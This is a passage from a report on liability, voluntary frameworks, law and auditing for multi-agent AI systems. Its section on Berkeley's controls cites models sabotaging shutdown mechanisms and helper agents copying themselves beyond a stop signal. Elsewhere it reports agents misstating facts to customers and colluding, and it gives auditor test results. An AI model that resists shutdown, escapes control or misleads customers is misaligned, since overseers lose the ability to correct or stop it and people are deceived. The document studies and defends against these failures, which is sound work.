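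Developers can correct such a fault for every customer at once. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they were not careless. The directive covers only injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it would not help someone whose insurance claim was wrongly refused. The developer also has a good defence when no model is defective, as when three payment agents together exceed a shared cap.

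A platform may be the only party that can see all the agents. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable for a defective laptop battery another company sold through its site, partly because Amazon had a central role in the sale. The same argument could apply to a platform that admits agents, carries their messages and takes a fee. But a platform liable for every agent's conduct might exclude small firms because it could not afford to check their agents.

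Under shared liability, a victim can claim the full amount from any of the responsible companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. The Product Liability Directive uses this approach when several companies are liable for the same damage. The victim does not have to reconstruct logs that only the companies hold. But shared liability can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If three companies each expect to bear $3,000 of a $9,000 loss, none of them gains by spending $4,000 to avoid it.

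The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a fault in an AI system causes $10,000 of harm a year at one insurer. The insurer could prevent it for $1,000 and the developer for $50,000, so the insurer should pay. If the same fault harms customers of 100 insurers, their separate fixes would cost $100,000 in total, so the developer should pay because it could protect everyone for $50,000.

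The cheapest remedy varies, so the best default is probably for policyholders to claim from the deployer, which they already know, and for the deployer to recover the money from any developer or platform at fault. On a shared platform, the contract can set out in advance how liability is divided. If an unidentified agent caused the loss, the deployer may have nobody to claim from, which is a reason to limit what such an agent can trigger.

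### Four voluntary frameworks

Several public bodies and research groups have published guidance on preventing these harms. Four efforts are especially relevant, and none is binding in itself.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under the framework, companies should limit risks before deployment, keep people accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* from the University of California, Berkeley extends NIST's general framework for AI risk to agents. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks common weaknesses in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and also works on agent identity and incidents, but it has no single framework for agents.

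| Framework | Collusion | Insider threat | Hallucination | Unethical behaviour | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Only as unintended coordination | As unauthorised actions | Yes, including errors that spread | As biased or unfair actions | Limit access; name who is accountable; test and monitor |
| Berkeley | Yes | As agents that subvert oversight | As misinformation that spreads between agents | As discrimination | Least privilege; human checkpoints; emergency shutdown |
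| OWASP | As an example of "rogue agents" | As privilege abuse and rogue agents | As a trigger of cascading failures | No | Minimal autonomy; fresh authorisation for sensitive steps |
| NIST | No | As "control incidents" | As "confabulation", in 2024 guidance on generative AI | As harmful bias, in the same guidance | Separate identities; minimal, revocable access; incident plans |

The gaps partly reflect different purposes. OWASP's list covers security, so an insurer that followed only that list could prevent credential theft and still keep honest customers waiting for months. Singapore's framework covers fairness but is less useful to a marketplace operator concerned about collusion. The insurer would do best to start with Singapore's division of responsibilities, use OWASP's list for security testing, and add its own tests for collusion and unfair treatment.

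### Do Berkeley's controls assume away the problem?

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* praises the Berkeley profile as the most comprehensive public framework for agents but argues that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". According to the article, the controls work only if agents pause for approval, accept being shut down and stay within a fixed scope. The article promotes its author's own list of 48 controls as the alternative.

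The objection to human checkpoints is partly right, because a checkpoint can come after the harm is done. Berkeley recommends a checkpoint after a certain time without supervision or a certain number of requests to other software. If one of an agent's 100 requests does irreversible harm, and it is equally likely to be any of them, a checkpoint after the fiftieth request will come too late half the time.

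But Berkeley also recommends a checkpoint when an agent requests something outside its approved scope, and software can hold that request before it is carried out. The article claims that agents do not work in separate steps where such a check would fit, yet its own remedy, human approval before sensitive actions, also depends on separate steps.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that the steps exist. They repaired the workflow in which an assistant asks a specialist for information, so that the software rejected any request without a verified record of the employee's permissions. In one new run, the software refused all three of the assistant's requests to the finance specialist because they lacked this record. Writing the permissions into the text of the question did not satisfy the check. The assistant then answered from a public directory.

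The article's second criticism concerns emergency shutdown. The Berkeley profile cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms. The article acknowledges that the profile recommends safeguards against this, but objects that it does not explain how they would work against an agent that tries to bypass them. This objection is fair, but it does not show that a shutdown must fail, because a bank can refuse an agent's revoked key whether or not the agent cooperates.

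The article is most convincing about groups of agents, since stopping one agent does not stop the helpers it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the stop signal to every helper, giving helpers a limited lifetime in case the signal fails, and capping how many can run at once. These measures work inside one organisation but cannot stop a helper that has copied itself to someone else's computers.

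The article and Berkeley differ less on scope than the article suggests. The article criticises Berkeley for fixing permissions in advance, but its own proposal compares each action with a list of approved ones, which also has to be written in advance. It does add a check at the moment of action. The criticism therefore exposes missing details in Berkeley's controls, especially for delegated work, but does not show that the controls are based on a false view of agents. The article also reports no test in which its own 48 controls do better.

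### What binding law requires in December 2026

AI laws are binding, unlike voluntary frameworks, but the main ones have no special rules for groups of agents. Some impose duties on model developers, and others regulate the systems that companies build with models.

| Measure | Who has duties | What it regulates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Models | In force |
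| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Providers and deployers | Systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Developers of the largest models | Models | In force |
| California Assembly Bill 316 | Anyone sued over AI they developed, modified or used | Defences in court | In force |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Developers and deployers | Systems | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Models | From January 2027 |
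| White House accord | Six signatory companies | Company controls | Voluntary |

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act also requires systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. That duty protects people, so it does not require one company's agent to identify itself to another's.

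The Act's strictest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk uses and include risk management, logging and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The list includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling household insurance claims.

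Even when these duties apply, it may be unclear what counts as the system, because the Act does not define agents or specify how to tell one system from several. If the insurer's four agents are one AI system, its risk assessment has to cover how they affect each other, but if they are four systems, each could pass its own assessment while the combination remains unsafe. Regulators should treat agents that produce one decision together as one system, because the decision is what affects people.

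The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects on a person. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An insurer therefore cannot assume that it escapes the rule by having one agent score claims and another refuse them.

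Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act creates similar duties from January 2027. WXXI News reports in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* that developers must register from November 2026. Neither law requires an insurer that rents agents to test how those agents work together.

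Assembly Bill 316 matters more to the insurer. A company sued over harm from AI that it developed, modified or used may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm or that someone else shares the blame. The law does not decide whether the deployer or the developer is responsible.

The Texas law prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage crime. It does not cover a delay that nobody intended, as in the laptop claim. The law can protect a company that follows NIST's voluntary risk framework and discovers a violation through its own review.

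The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 creates no such duties. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A court cannot enforce these promises as it could a statute, though a company that falsely advertised its compliance might still face a claim for deceiving consumers. In California, by contrast, the state can seek a penalty if a large developer departs from its published safety framework.

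### What an audit can show

The value of an external auditor depends on what the auditor can see and check. The audit and repair procedure that Ma and colleagues tested gives some idea of what is possible when the records are complete:

1. An auditor agent receives the messages, tool calls and company rules from a run, without being told whether a failure occurred.
2. For each problem, it identifies where the agents' work met, how the problem developed, which rule no longer held and which steps prove it. It also proposes a remedy.
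3. A program checks that the cited steps exist, and a separate assessment checks whether they support the finding.
4. A repair agent changes the workflow, and a reviewer agent can send the change back.
5. The researchers run the repaired workflow again and audit the new records.

The table compares auditors based on different models, using the same 100 records, 44 of them with a known failure.

| Auditor | Known failures found | Other runs flagged | Findings whose citations led to real steps |
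|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 of 44 | 33 of 56 | 80 of 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 of 44 | 28 of 56 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 of 44 | 22 of 56 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 18 of 44 | 10 of 56 | 21 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free-text audit | 43 of 44 | 42 of 56 | 42 of 87 |

The full procedure hardly improved detection for GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 43 of the 44 failures with a simple request for an audit. The procedure's main benefit was that people could check nearly every finding against the record. Detection depended more on the choice of model, so a company should test its auditor with planted failures before relying on it.

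The 33 flagged runs without a known failure may still contain real problems. Ma and colleagues checked four of these findings against the records and judged all four to be real. In one run, the agents told a customer that a promised price guarantee was still in place, although the account showed no such change. In another, an agent overlooked an approval and asked for it again. The researchers chose these four because they were easy to trace, so the others may be weaker.

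Extra findings create work even when they are accurate. Suppose 5 percent of a company's runs contain the failure it is looking for, and the GPT-5.6 Sol auditor performs as it did in the study. In 1,000 runs, it would flag all 50 with the failure and about 560 others, so only about one flagged run in twelve would contain that failure. The company would have to rank the findings by severity or accept a large backlog.

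### Did the repairs work?

After the repairs, failures recurred in 3 of 100 runs, all in the discount workflow. The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall failure rate is 1.0 to 8.5 percent, but this rate means little without the same model's failure rate before the repairs.

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for the new runs, but only one of the five original comparisons included it. For the other four, the closest model available for comparison is GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same generation.

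| Failure | Before the repair | After the repair, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Payments exceed the shared cap | 2 of 6 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0 of 20 |
| Report falsely blames the vendor | 0 of 12 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 0 of 20 |
| Email misstates the discount's status | 2 of 15 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 3 of 20 |
| Restricted information reaches the employee | 6 of 9 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 0 of 20 |
| Contract goes to the wrong reviewer | 4 of 24 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 0 of 20 |

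On this rough comparison, the repairs to the payment cap and the information requests clearly helped, and the contract repair probably did too. No run blamed the vendor after the repair, but this is weak evidence that the repair worked, because a similar model had not made that mistake even before it. The discount workflow did not improve, with errors in 13 percent of runs before and 15 percent after.

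GPT-5.6 Sol also served as the auditor and judged the meaning of texts in the new runs, so the auditor, the judge and the audited agents could all miss the same problems. A payment ledger shows whether the cap held, whichever model reads it, but deciding whether an email misleads a customer requires interpretation, so people or a different model should check a sample.

An audit like this can show that a particular rule failed in a particular run, and retesting can show whether a repair helped under the same conditions, but the audit cannot show that the company chose the right rules. In the laptop claim, for example, an auditor who checks only the seven-day targets will find that every agent met them.

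The auditor also had the complete record of every agent, whereas an insurer can provide complete records only for its own agents. On a shared platform, an external auditor would need a contractual right to the other companies' logs. In an open environment, the auditor could check what the insurer's agent received and how it responded, but could rarely find out why the other agent sent it.
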